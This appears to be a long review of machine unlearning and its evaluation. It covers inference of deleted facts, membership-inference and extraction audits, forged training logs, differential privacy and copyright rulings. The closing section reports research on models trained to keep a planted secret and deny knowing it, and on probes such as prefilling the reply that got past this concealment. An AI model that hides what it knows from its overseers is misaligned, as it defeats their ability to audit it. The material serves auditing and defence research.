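A developer can delete a fact completely and still leave enough related facts for someone to work it out. Deeb and Roger avoided this complication by testing with independent facts. Most facts about real people and places are connected, so an evaluator who recovers a deleted fact has to ask whether the model kept it or whether it was inferred from the facts that remain.

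### The older problem in databases

Designers of secure databases have faced this problem for decades. A multilevel database gives every record a classification and every user a clearance, and it shows users only the records that their clearance covers. *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems* (Su and Ozsoyoglu, 1991) gives the example of a table of warships and their weapons. If a user who is allowed to see only some of the records knows that every warship carries the same set of weapons, the user can infer forbidden records from the permitted ones.

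The access rules worked as designed here, because the database never displayed a forbidden record. The user already knew the missing premise, so nobody could have found it by searching the database. To prevent the inference, the designer has to account for rules that users may already know when classifying records, which can mean hiding harmless records because of what they imply. *Inference Detection in Database Systems* adds that analysing the rules in a database's design isn't enough, because users can also exploit regularities in the data itself.

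A related problem is aggregation, where each record is harmless but the collection is sensitive. For example, an intelligence agency's full telephone directory reveals how many people work there and in which departments, even though a single entry reveals little. Ashby, Jajodia and Smith, in *NCSC Technical Report*, discuss inference and aggregation together for the US National Computer Security Center. A workplace assistant can have both problems even if it follows every document's permissions.

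### Inference during training

A language model can infer facts during training that are not stated in its training data. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between a known city and one of five places with labels like "City 50337". The places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but the labels were not identified in the training data. Every known city was at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures. When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five.

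GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it received up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead of through fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the cities during training. This is a problem for data filtering, because a filter that checks one document at a time would find nothing to remove.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both models. The researchers still thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could make such inferences in situations that matter for safety. The training data in the study was also unusually favourable, with about 5,000 clues per city and no irrelevant documents.

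Later experiments found the same kind of inference in less artificial settings. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learned to write insecure code and could then describe its code as insecure, though no example had stated this. Another model learned to give 19th-century names for birds and began to answer other questions as if it lived in that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups the insecure-code result with the city result. Neither experiment repeats the city test, so neither gives a newer figure to compare with the 56%.

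### An invented birthplace

Suppose that Ida Velk, an invented person, was born in Harn, one of 20 equally large towns in her country. A developer deletes her birthplace from a model at her request, but the model still contains the facts that she went to school in Harn, speaks its dialect, and got her first passport from the local office. The table starts with 2,000 people from that country and shows who remains after each clue is applied in turn.

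| Clues so far | Born in Harn | Born elsewhere | Chance of Harn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| School in Harn | 60 | 38 | 61% |
| And the dialect | 48 | 27 | 64% |
| And the passport office | 43 | 24 | 64% |

The figures assume that 60% of people born in Harn went to school there, compared with 2% of everyone else. Once someone knows the school, the other two clues add almost no evidence about birthplace, because a child who moved to Harn at three would probably pick up the dialect and would use the same passport office.

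An evaluator who treats the clues as independent will badly overestimate the leak. Suppose 10% of all people born elsewhere speak the dialect and 20% used that office. Multiplying the 38 newcomers by both rates leaves fewer than one, so the chance that the person was born in Harn appears to be 98%.

### Measuring what a model still implies

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) calls unlearning "superficial" if it removes a fact but leaves others from which it can be deduced by fixed logical rules, and "deep" if no such deduction remains. This definition would not cover Ida's birthplace, which can be inferred from the clues but is not proved by any of them.

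Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, allow for uncertain inferences. They write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris, capital of, France", and treat the facts as links in a graph. Their test has four steps:

1. They unlearn 200 facts that the model knows, taken from YAGO3-10, a public collection of over a million facts.
2. They ask the unlearned model about related facts, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the options. They measure its confidence by the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where the p's are the adjusted probabilities of the three options. H is 0 when the model is certain, and they keep the facts that it affirms with H ≤ 1.
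3. They join these facts into chains of up to three links that connect the deleted fact's subject to its object.
4. A stronger model, o4-mini, acts as the judge. It reads the chains and the confidence scores, and rates from 0 to 5 how surely the deleted fact follows from them.

The forgetting score is the average fall in this rating as a share of the rating before unlearning. A score of 1 means the judge can no longer infer anything, and 0 means no change. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also calculated the score using only the deleted fact and the model's confidence in it.

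Including the related facts lowered the score in all 40 combinations of model, unlearning method and training format. Wei and colleagues stress that the score fell by over 30% in more than half of them. But in 23 of the 40, the score for the deleted fact alone was already below 0.2, so the model had forgotten little to begin with. A drop from 0.027 to 0.007, for example, counts as a 74% fall.

The 12 cases in which unlearning looked fairly successful, with a direct score above 0.6, are more useful, and their median fall was 15%. In ten of them, unlearning had also changed more than a fifth of the model's answers about neighbouring facts, which makes inference harder but leaves a worse model. In the other two, a score of about 0.70 fell to 0.59 and 0.53. The direct scores in those two cases did overestimate forgetting, but by much less than the headline percentages suggest.

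The judge may also overestimate what can be inferred. After unlearning, one model no longer assigned high confidence to the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The judge still inferred this because the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, which owns Brookfield Place. That is weak evidence, since a property company can own buildings by many architects. The judge was also given the answer it was meant to infer. Wei and colleagues found that its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 facts, but the students worked from the same instructions. Asking the judge to rate false alternatives, such as another building in Toronto, would show how much its ratings depend on having the answer.

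Wei and colleagues define a fact as unlearned if the judge's rating is at or below a chosen limit. A judge that reasons better may infer more from the same chains, so a model that passes this year could fail next year with the same weights.

### The cost of deleting the premises

If a model can infer a forgotten fact from the facts that remain, the developer can delete some of those too. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried this on two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using facts about Harry Potter characters. For example, a model can infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings if it knows that Arthur is the father of both.

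Deleting either of those two premises breaks the chain. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain they have found. A fact's weight rises with the model's confidence in it. The table gives their results for a version of NPO that also trains on retained facts. For each model, the first figure scores how far unlearning weakened the known chains, from 0 to 1, and the second is the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same.

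| Facts unlearned | Gemma: chains weakened | Gemma: answers unchanged | Qwen: chains weakened | Qwen: answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.39 | 93% | 0.56 | 95% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% | 0.88 | 89% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% | 0.95 | 61% |

The minimum cut worked well on Qwen, but on Gemma the developer would have to either leave many chains usable or destroy much of what the model knows about the novels. The scores also cover only 100 targets. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of targets on Qwen from 50 to 200, the average score across methods fell from 0.99 to 0.73.

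Unlearning target facts sometimes also damages the premises from which they can be inferred. Ordinary NPO on Qwen scored 0.79 when Wang and colleagues unlearned only the targets. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) report a pattern that may have the same cause. Before unlearning, models were more likely to recall facts with more connections to other knowledge, but after unlearning they were less likely to recall them. The connections that make a fact easier to infer may also make it easier to disrupt.

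### Tests beyond the forget set

People who want a model to unlearn a novel for copyright reasons may expect it to lose the characters and style as well as the facts. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that tests limited to the forget set or close copies of it cannot check whether this has happened. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and on fan fiction about them, then unlearned one novel with NPO. A membership inference test suggested that the model had forgotten sentences from the related fan fiction less when they were less similar to the novel.

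This is a poor example because the fan fiction was in the training data and nobody had tried to make the model unlearn it. The test correctly indicated that the model had seen it.

Their main experiment uses new sentences instead. They fine-tune a copy of the model on the forget set and use it to write sentences that the fine-tuning has made more probable. They then rephrase these sentences until the model's internal activity on them is far from its activity on the forget set. They argue that a reliable test of unlearning should give similar results for the forget set and the new sentences.

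In 77 of 126 comparisons (61.1%), the average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation. Differences this large appeared in 38 of 42 comparisons for the novel, 22 of 42 for dangerous biology and 17 of 42 for toxic comments. The new sentences usually looked less forgotten than the forget set, but in nine cases they looked more forgotten.

These results show that a score on the forget set may not apply to related text. They are weaker evidence that the model retains the novel's content. Fine-tuning on one fantasy novel probably raises the likelihood of many sentences in that style, and a model fine-tuned only on the other 11 books would also have learned that style. Because of the compute required, Jia and colleagues left out tests that need a reference model. For the novel, though, they could have made one by repeating their fine-tuning without that book.

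### Whether an inferable fact counts as retained

Wu, Wei, Wang and their colleagues hold that a model has not forgotten a fact if someone can still deduce it from the facts the model retains. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) instead aim for the unlearned model to match the reference model, so it should infer the fact if the reference model would.

Suppose a reference model that was never trained on Ida's birthplace gives Harn a 64% chance. An unlearned model that also gives 64% behaves as if it had never been trained on the record. One that gives 95% has probably retained some of the record. One that gives 1% is suppressing the answer, and a user who notices that every clue points to Harn might take this as a hint that Harn is correct.

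This matters for TOFU, whose reference model answers many questions about the forgotten authors correctly. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found correct answers even to some questions that seem hard to guess, and suggests that the retained authors resemble the forgotten ones. Yang and Yeung measured the reference model's loss at about 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten authors, compared with about 8 on similar questions about facts that no model had learned. They then used the loss on those unfamiliar questions as the standard for forgetting, as a tester without a reference model might. Their test rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs, but a model could have met that standard only by having a higher loss on the forgotten authors than the reference model had.

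They also prove that this problem can be unavoidable. Take two cases that look identical to a tester without a reference model, but where the retained data implies the forgotten fact in only one. The right target differs between the cases, so any rule based on what the tester sees must get at least one of them wrong. To find out which kind of case they face, testers can estimate what Yang and Yeung call headroom:

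headroom = reference model's loss on the forget set − original model's loss on the forget set

Headroom near zero means that the facts can be inferred. A tester without a reference model can estimate headroom by replacing the reference model's loss with the loss of an earlier version of the tested model, from before it learned any of the facts, with the supporting evidence in its prompt. In a controlled experiment, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true headroom. But the tester has to know what the supporting evidence is, and in the warship example the crucial premise was not in the database.

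Meeting Yang and Yeung's standard may not help Ida. If she wanted to keep her birthplace secret, a system with a 64% chance of naming it fails to protect her confidentiality, even if the unlearning was perfect. The developer can truthfully say it removed the record, but not that nobody can learn her birthplace from the system. To judge how much the system adds, an evaluator should compare the 64% with an outsider's chance of working out her birthplace without it. That chance is 5% if the clues are private, but already 64% if her school, dialect and passport office are all on a public web page.

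Jia and colleagues say the purpose of unlearning should determine how it is tested, which seems right. But they treat privacy as deleting exact records, and reserve the wider tests for copyright and safety. Ida's request concerns privacy, and testing only for the exact record would miss the most likely way for someone to find out where she was born.

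## Testing for traces of one person's data or one copyrighted work

When a person asks a developer to delete their data, or a publisher objects to the use of a novel, the developer often claims that the data or novel no longer influences the model. Tests of hazardous knowledge average over hundreds of questions, but a good average doesn't help a person whose own record still influences the model. Even the fact that a record was in the training data can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model on its cancer patients' records, an employer who can tell that a job applicant's record was among them learns that the applicant has had cancer, even if the model never repeats a word of the record.

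Membership inference tests whether an item was in the training data. Extraction goes further and gets the model to reproduce the item.

### Comparing models with and without the item

A model usually predicts its training text better than new text, so the simplest membership test flags any text with a low loss. This test makes obvious mistakes. A proverb has a low loss in almost any model, while a list of serial numbers may have a high loss even in a model that trained on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore compare each item only with itself. Their likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, has four steps:

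1. Train many comparison models on random samples of similar data, some with the item and some without it.
2. Record each model's score on the item, such as its loss.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from the models trained with the item and another to the scores from the rest.
4. Take the score of the model under test and calculate how likely it is under each curve:

Λ = p(score | trained with the item) ÷ p(score | trained without it)

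Suppose the scores average 6 with the item and 3 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the tested model scores 5.5. Then Λ is about 20. Someone who began with even odds should now put the chance that the item was in the training data at 95%.

The tester also has to decide how large Λ must be before flagging an item. Carlini and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that wrongly flags very few items outside the training data, such as 0.1% (the false-positive rate), and reporting the share of training items it correctly flags (the true-positive rate).

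### How an average hides exposed people

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, barely better than chance, but among a million people the first attack identifies 1,000 with certainty, while the second is useless against anyone.

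A test can also beat chance on average without reliably identifying any training data. On a standard image classifier, the simple loss test was right 60% of the time but caught no training items at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It succeeded instead on high-loss images, and the 1% with the highest loss all came from outside the training data.

A high loss on an item seems to be useful evidence of absence only if the model has not been through unlearning. Many unlearning methods deliberately raise the loss on the forget set, so a high loss afterward may mean that the developer tried to make the model unlearn the item.

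### What audits find after unlearning

To audit unlearning, a tester has to run the unlearning method on the comparison models too. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) did this with U-LiRA, a version of LiRA that compares models that learned an item and then unlearned it with models that never saw it. They trained 256 image classifiers and ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per classifier, giving 10,240 unlearned models per method.

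The best of the older tests, which apply one rule to every item, was less than 55% accurate against the two strongest unlearning methods. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing, which is 50% accurate, was two to three times as large. For example, if the older test were 54% accurate, U-LiRA would be 58% to 62% accurate.

The researchers also fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 language model on 300 handmade examples, including invented salaries and strings of random characters. With one unlearning method, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for everything except the random strings. Those were hardest to detect after two passes of unlearning, but by the tenth pass they were as detectable as before any unlearning, because the model assigned them such low probability that they stood out.

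Deleting some people's data can also affect people who did not ask for deletion. When one unlearning method was used on image classifiers, the attack then worked better than before on nearly 70% of the items that were not deleted.

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, found two weaknesses in U-LiRA. It tests randomly chosen items, most of which a model hardly memorises. It also compares unlearned models with retrained ones, although unlearning changes a model's scores even on items it was never trained on. Their test, RULI, instead compares unlearned models with models that went through unlearning but were never trained on the item. They also tested a mix of well-protected items and vulnerable ones, which an ordinary LiRA test had confidently detected before unlearning.

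The table shows the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate for images unlearned with a method called Scrub. Random guessing would score 1%.

| Items tested | U-LiRA | RULI |
|---|---|---|
| Random items from one class | 1.13% | 1.7% |
| Vulnerable items | 8.6% | 11.8% |

Most of the difference comes from choosing the right items, and the better test adds comparatively little. With another unlearning method, a form of gradient ascent, RULI detected 22.75% of the vulnerable items and none of the protected ones.

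Even at 11.8%, this is a weak test for absence. If an item has a 50% chance of being in the training data, a flag raises that chance to 92%, but the lack of a flag lowers it only to 47%, so a person whose record passes the audit learns almost nothing about whether it was used.

Naderloui and colleagues also distinguish the claim that removed items are undetectable from the claim that the model matches one retrained without them. Developers tend to merge the two. A method that prunes small weights left vulnerable items almost undetectable, with a true-positive rate of 1.4%. But a second test, for whether an output came from the unlearned model or a retrained one, caught 23.3%, so the method had hidden the items without reproducing the retrained model. It had also damaged the model's memory of other unusual images. Accuracy on the vulnerable items it was supposed to keep was 45%, compared with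 96% after retraining.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* that many audits of language models fail before unlearning begins. A model can predict an ordinary unseen comment about as well as one from its training data, so a test can't tell the two apart even in the original model. In other absence tests, this would be called a failed positive control. *SMI* (2026) calls the result "illusory forgetting", because the auditor mistakes a failed attack for successful unlearning.

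Du and colleagues' U-LiRA+ audit, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, adds deliberately mislabelled texts to the training data. A model is unlikely to predict these wrong labels unless it has memorised them. One experiment used a model that classified comments by the writer's age, and applied gradient ascent to make it unlearn some of the comments. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, U-LiRA's true-positive rate fell from 21.01% before unlearning to 1.63% after it, while U-LiRA+ still had a true-positive rate of 17.23% after unlearning.

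Both results can be correct because they describe different texts. The method may hide ordinary comments well and unusual ones badly. A person deciding whether to trust a deletion needs to know which kind their record resembles. An address or a rare diagnosis is probably closer to the unusual kind.

### Unlearning can point to what it removed

Anyone with access to a model before and after a deletion can look for texts whose scores changed. Du and colleagues tried this with 64 texts and counted how many an attacker could identify correctly with only one mistake. With the best scoring rule for each method, the attacker identified about 28 texts after full retraining and between 10 and 22 after four unlearning methods. Retraining removes a text most thoroughly, which also makes the change easiest to see.

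An attacker who has the weights from before and after unlearning may be able to recover the deleted text. Du and colleagues searched for a text whose unlearning would produce the observed change in the weights. For one small model trained on 1,000 texts, they recovered about 81% of the words of a single text removed with gradient ascent, and for another model they recovered 44%. The attacker has to know which unlearning method the developer used, and texts should be harder to recover when many are deleted at once.

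*FUMA*, by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, tested attacks that needed only the unlearned model. Each model had unlearned the answer to one question, and the attacker had to pick that question out of five. The best attack was right 23% of the time using the model's outputs, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing, and 99% of the time using its weights.

The 99% figure probably overstates how well the attack would usually work. The developer had made the change in a small set of added weights, and the attack compared those weights with the rest of the model. An attack that did not make this comparison was right 40.5% of the time. The developer also made 600 passes over a single question during unlearning, which would leave a stronger trace than a routine deletion.

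### Why the tests are weak on large language models

The audits above used image classifiers or language models fine-tuned on small datasets. In pretraining, a language model may process a text only once among billions of others, so the text leaves a much fainter trace.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, checked whether a strong test could tell if a given item was in a model's training data. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights and ran the test, LiRA, with 128 comparison models for each target. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training item above a random outside item. Guessing gives 0.5. Under typical training conditions the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. The test did better when training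 data was repeated. On one small model, its AUC was 0.620 after a single pass over the data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much.

Nobody outside a leading laboratory can train 128 copies of a commercial model, so most testers use weaker methods that need no comparison models. The reported AUC for some of these methods is around 0.8, but the evaluations behind such figures were often flawed. In one popular benchmark, the training items were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the items outside the training data were from after 2023, so a method could score well by picking out articles that mentioned recent events. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, point out that "blind" methods, which never consult the model, can beat the published attacks on such benchmarks. They propose comparing text that a model was trained on just before a saved point in its training with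 text it was trained on just after, since both come from the same source.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched training and outside texts by vocabulary and, where they could, by date and quality. They also discarded outside texts that shared 20% or more of their 13-word sequences with the training data. A classifier that saw only the words scored 0.50, no better than chance, so the matching had worked. The best of 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models averaged 0.68. The best attack that needed no labelled examples was one of the simplest. It compares a text's loss with how far ordinary compression software can shrink the text. It scored 0.59 on pretraining text and 0.78 on data from the middle stage of training, where the higher score came mainly from curated mathematics problems that were easy to detect. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the texts, some scores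 moved by as much as 0.42, which could make a useless test look excellent.

These results weaken accusations and denials equally. A publisher can't prove much with an AUC of 0.59, and a developer who runs the same test and finds nothing has done little to show that the publisher's book is absent.

### Stronger evidence that a text was in the training data

In a lawsuit, the plaintiff also has to show that the test rarely flags a model that wasn't trained on the disputed text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this is impossible for a commercial model. Measuring the false-positive rate would require training the same model repeatedly without the disputed text, and outsiders lack the data and money to do that.

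Substitutes for the missing model also have problems. Newer articles differ from older ones in more than whether the model trained on them. An author's unpublished drafts look like a better comparison, but reviewers quote the published version and fans copy it, so a model could favour that text over the drafts without having trained on the book itself. Rezaei and Liu (2022) report in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that the tests often flag close neighbours of a training item as well as the item.

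Zhang and colleagues recommend planting evidence in advance. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. Later, it asks how probable the model finds that number compared with all the others. If the model never trained on the number, the true one has no reason to rank high, so

false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

where N is the number of possible identifiers and k is the lowest rank that the site would accept as proof. With a billion possible numbers, the chance that the true one ranks first by accident is at most one in a billion. This calculation needs no comparison model, but it works only if the site chose the number at random and the developer's data did not influence the choice.

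The same number could help check a deletion, after which its rank should be no better than chance. But one middling rank is weak evidence of deletion, and a rank near the bottom would suggest that the developer had suppressed the number.

For works already published without such a marker, extraction is the strongest evidence. Even if a model that never saw a passage gave each correct next token a probability of one half, which is generous for original prose, it would produce 50 correct tokens in a row only about once in 10^15 attempts. A tester must also rule out other sources, such as a web search that placed the passage in the prompt. Extraction can't show which copy the model learned from. A developer may have deleted the publisher's file but still have the passage from a fan site.

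Failed extraction is much weaker evidence than successful extraction. Hayes and colleagues (2025) found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well LiRA detected it. A model may carry a detectable trace of a text that it can't reproduce, so a developer who runs only one of these tests may miss what the other would find.

### Why weights alone cannot certify a deletion

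All these tests look for traces in a finished model. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that inspecting the weights cannot show whether a developer used an item, because training with or without it can produce the same weights.

At each training step, the software calculates a correction for every example in a small batch and moves the weights by the average. Corrections of 2 and 4 average 3, and so do corrections of 1 and 5. A developer can therefore look for a batch that omits the disputed item but has nearly the same average, and record it in the training log in place of the real one. The developer could then leave the model unchanged and claim to have unlearned the item. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and they carried it out on standard models and datasets.

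Showing that the model could have come out the same without the item does not show that nobody is harmed. The forger picked the substitute batch because it reproduces the item's effect, so if the item had been different, the weights would have been different too. Under Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, which depends on whether the weights would have differed, the information is still there.

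Researchers disagree about how easily someone could forge a log in practice. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that a randomly drawn batch is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery unless someone has engineered the data, and cites earlier work arguing that forgeries are hard to make and possible to detect. Detection depends partly on how large a mismatch the inspector accepts. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that an inspector who repeats a training step may have to accept small differences from the logged result, because different hardware and software give slightly different results.

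Even if forging is impractical, the weights alone don't show how a model was trained. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can claim only to have run a particular unlearning procedure, and must let outsiders check that it did. One suitable procedure trains several models on separate parts of the data and combines their answers, so that deleting an item requires retraining only the model that used it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a way for a developer to prove cryptographically, without revealing the data, that it carried out unlearning as claimed, and adds defences against two known forging methods. Such a proof covers only the data that the developer declares, so it can't rule out a second copy of the record under another name.

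### Limiting an item's influence by construction

Some procedures come with a mathematical limit on what any test could find. The limit uses two numbers, ε and δ. Two random processes X and Y are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. Smaller values of ε and δ make the processes harder to tell apart.

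- **Differential privacy** applies this to training. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if A(D) and A(D′) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record.
- **Certified removal**, or certified unlearning, applies it to deletion. An unlearning algorithm meets the standard if, for every forget set, the unlearned model is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from one that a fixed reference algorithm produces from the retain set alone.

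Differential privacy protects every record from the start, while certified removal lets the original model learn freely from a record and limits what remains after someone requests its deletion.

The definition also limits how well the membership tests described above can work. The true-positive rate of any test, including tests not yet invented, can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. With δ near zero and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε = 1 caps the true-positive rate at 0.27% and ε = 5 caps it at 15%. With ε = 7 the cap exceeds 100%, so the guarantee sets no limit at that false-positive rate. Readers can therefore learn very little from a developer's claim of differential privacy if the developer doesn't state ε.

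Protection also depends on whether the guarantee covers a record or a person. If it covers single records with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, someone with ten records gets only ε = 5. A novelist whose book appears on hundreds of websites may have no useful protection. Neither kind of guarantee limits what other people's records imply about someone, so Ida Velk's birthplace could still come out at 64%.

A guarantee also fails if its assumptions are false. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) built a test that calculates a lower limit for ε. They repeatedly trained a model, unlearned a random selection of data, and guessed from the result which data had been unlearned. More accurate guesses mean that ε must be larger.

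On an image classifier, an unlearning method with a valid certificate gave a limit near 0, while methods without certificates often gave limits in the tens. The highest limit, 142.5, came from a method whose certificate requires the loss to have a simple bowl shape, which a neural network's loss does not have.

A low limit from this test does not confirm a certificate. The limit for the certified method was near 0 even at settings where its certificate allowed an ε of 100,000, so either the method protects data far better than its proof guarantees or the test missed something. Plain gradient ascent, which has no certificate, got 0.17 on a model trained on Shakespeare's plays and about 80 on the image classifier. Sarmasarkar and colleagues therefore present the test as a way to refute guarantees. They ran it on small models, and the certified methods they tested have not yet been shown to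 work on anything like a commercial language model.

### What regulators and courts ask for

European data protection law puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, which set the "insignificant" threshold for calling a model anonymous, national authorities check each claim. The relevant evidence includes records of how the developer selected and cleaned the data, any use of differential privacy, and tests against attacks such as membership inference and extraction. If the documents do not support the claim, an authority can find that the developer has failed to demonstrate compliance without first extracting anyone's data.

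If a developer reports only that an attack was right 51% of the time, the authority can't see the results for the most exposed people, which are the results it most needs. A low true-positive rate on vulnerable items would be better evidence, and a differential privacy guarantee with a small ε would be better still.

In copyright disputes, the claimant usually has to produce the first evidence. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. Simple prompts had led ChatGPT to reproduce much of the lyrics, and the court compared these outputs with the originals. It used the extraction argument without calculating a probability, and considered the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

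OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts, only patterns learned from all the data. The court held that lyrics a model can reproduce are fixed in its weights, and that this counts as copying even if the weights express them only as probabilities. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs. The judgment was open to appeal.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The judge found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, and held that the model was therefore not an "infringing copy". The two courts applied different laws to different models, but both rulings depended partly on whether the weights contained the work.

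Under the Munich court's reasoning, a filter that blocks song lyrics would prevent further infringing outputs but leave the copy in the weights. GEMA could use a few prompts and a printed song text to show that the copy was there. But to show that it had been removed, a developer would need extraction attempts that fail even with access to the weights, a comparison with a model that never saw the lyrics, and a record of the removal that an outside expert could check.

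## Auditing models trained to keep a secret

When a tester searches a commercial model for a deleted record and finds nothing, they rarely learn whether the record was there. To measure how often probes miss, researchers try them on secret-keeping models, which are trained to use a planted fact but deny knowing it. Since the researchers know the fact is there, these models serve as positive controls. They are an especially hard case because they have been trained to withhold the fact when questioned.

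### Three planted secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, turned openly available models into secret-keepers of three kinds:

- **A secret word.** Each model had one word: "gold", "moon" or "flag". It trained on 300 conversations in which an assistant gives hints and a user guesses, and on 150 in which the assistant refuses to name the word. The word itself never appeared in the training text, so the model had to infer it from the hints.
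- **An encoded instruction.** The prompt contains an ordinary question and a second instruction, such as to answer in the style of a telegram, written in Base64, a standard way of turning data into a string of letters and digits. About 43,000 examples taught the model to obey the encoded instruction, and 5,000 taught it not to reveal what the instruction was.
- **The user's gender.** One version trained on 500 answers that suit a woman and another on 500 that suit a man. A further 225 examples, mostly refusals to state the user's gender, taught the models to deny knowing it.

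A probe that finds no secret has missed something only if the model learned one, so the researchers first tested whether each model had. They asked the secret-word models to choose any word and hint at it, and gave the encoded-instruction model 20 instructions it had not seen in training. The gender models answered 400 two-option questions, such as which pair of sex chromosomes the user has. All of them did far better than the original models, and about as well as an original model with the secret in its prompt.

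The auditor was a smaller language model. It was told what kind of secret to look for and shown one exchange with the secret-keeper and the output of one probe. It then got one guess if the secret was the word or the gender, and five if it was the instruction. GPT-4 scored how close each of the five came in meaning to the actual instruction, and only the best one counted.

### What each probe recovered

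Four of the probes were black-box. The simplest was to ask the model directly. The second filled the prompt with many sample conversations in which an assistant gives its secrets away. In the third, the tester wrote the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue. In the fourth, the tester had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because its secrecy training had mostly covered replies.

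The white-box probes read the model's internal activity. Besides the logit lens, the researchers used a method that looked for the words whose internal representations were most similar to that activity. They also used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a layer's activity into many features, each tending to respond to one theme. The auditor received either written descriptions of the active features or the words most similar to them. Another probe added random noise to the activity, in the hope of disrupting whatever stopped the model from revealing the secret.

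The table shows the auditor's success in percent when the conversation asked about the secret directly. For the instruction, it shows the average score of the best guess.

| Probe | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Many examples in the prompt | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Random noise in the activity | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
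| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Words similar to the activity | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder, descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder, words | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Starting the model's answer | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Writing the user's turn | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Guessing gets the gender right half the time, so asking directly gained nothing there. The best black-box probe recovered it almost always.

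The encoded instruction was a weaker secret than its name suggests, because it sat in the prompt and anyone who recognises Base64 can decode it in seconds. The researchers deliberately chose an auditor that could not decode it, so the score of 96.8 means that the auditor got the model to do the decoding.

Even the best probe in the table found the secret word less than one time in ten in English. Cywiński and colleagues think training had strongly suppressed that particular English word, and success rose notably when they asked for it in another language.

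### Why the black-box probes did best

Secrecy training had taught these models how to begin a reply to a question that probes for the secret. If the tester writes the beginning of the reply, or has the model write the user's message instead, the model is in a situation that the training barely covered, and the most probable continuation contains the secret.

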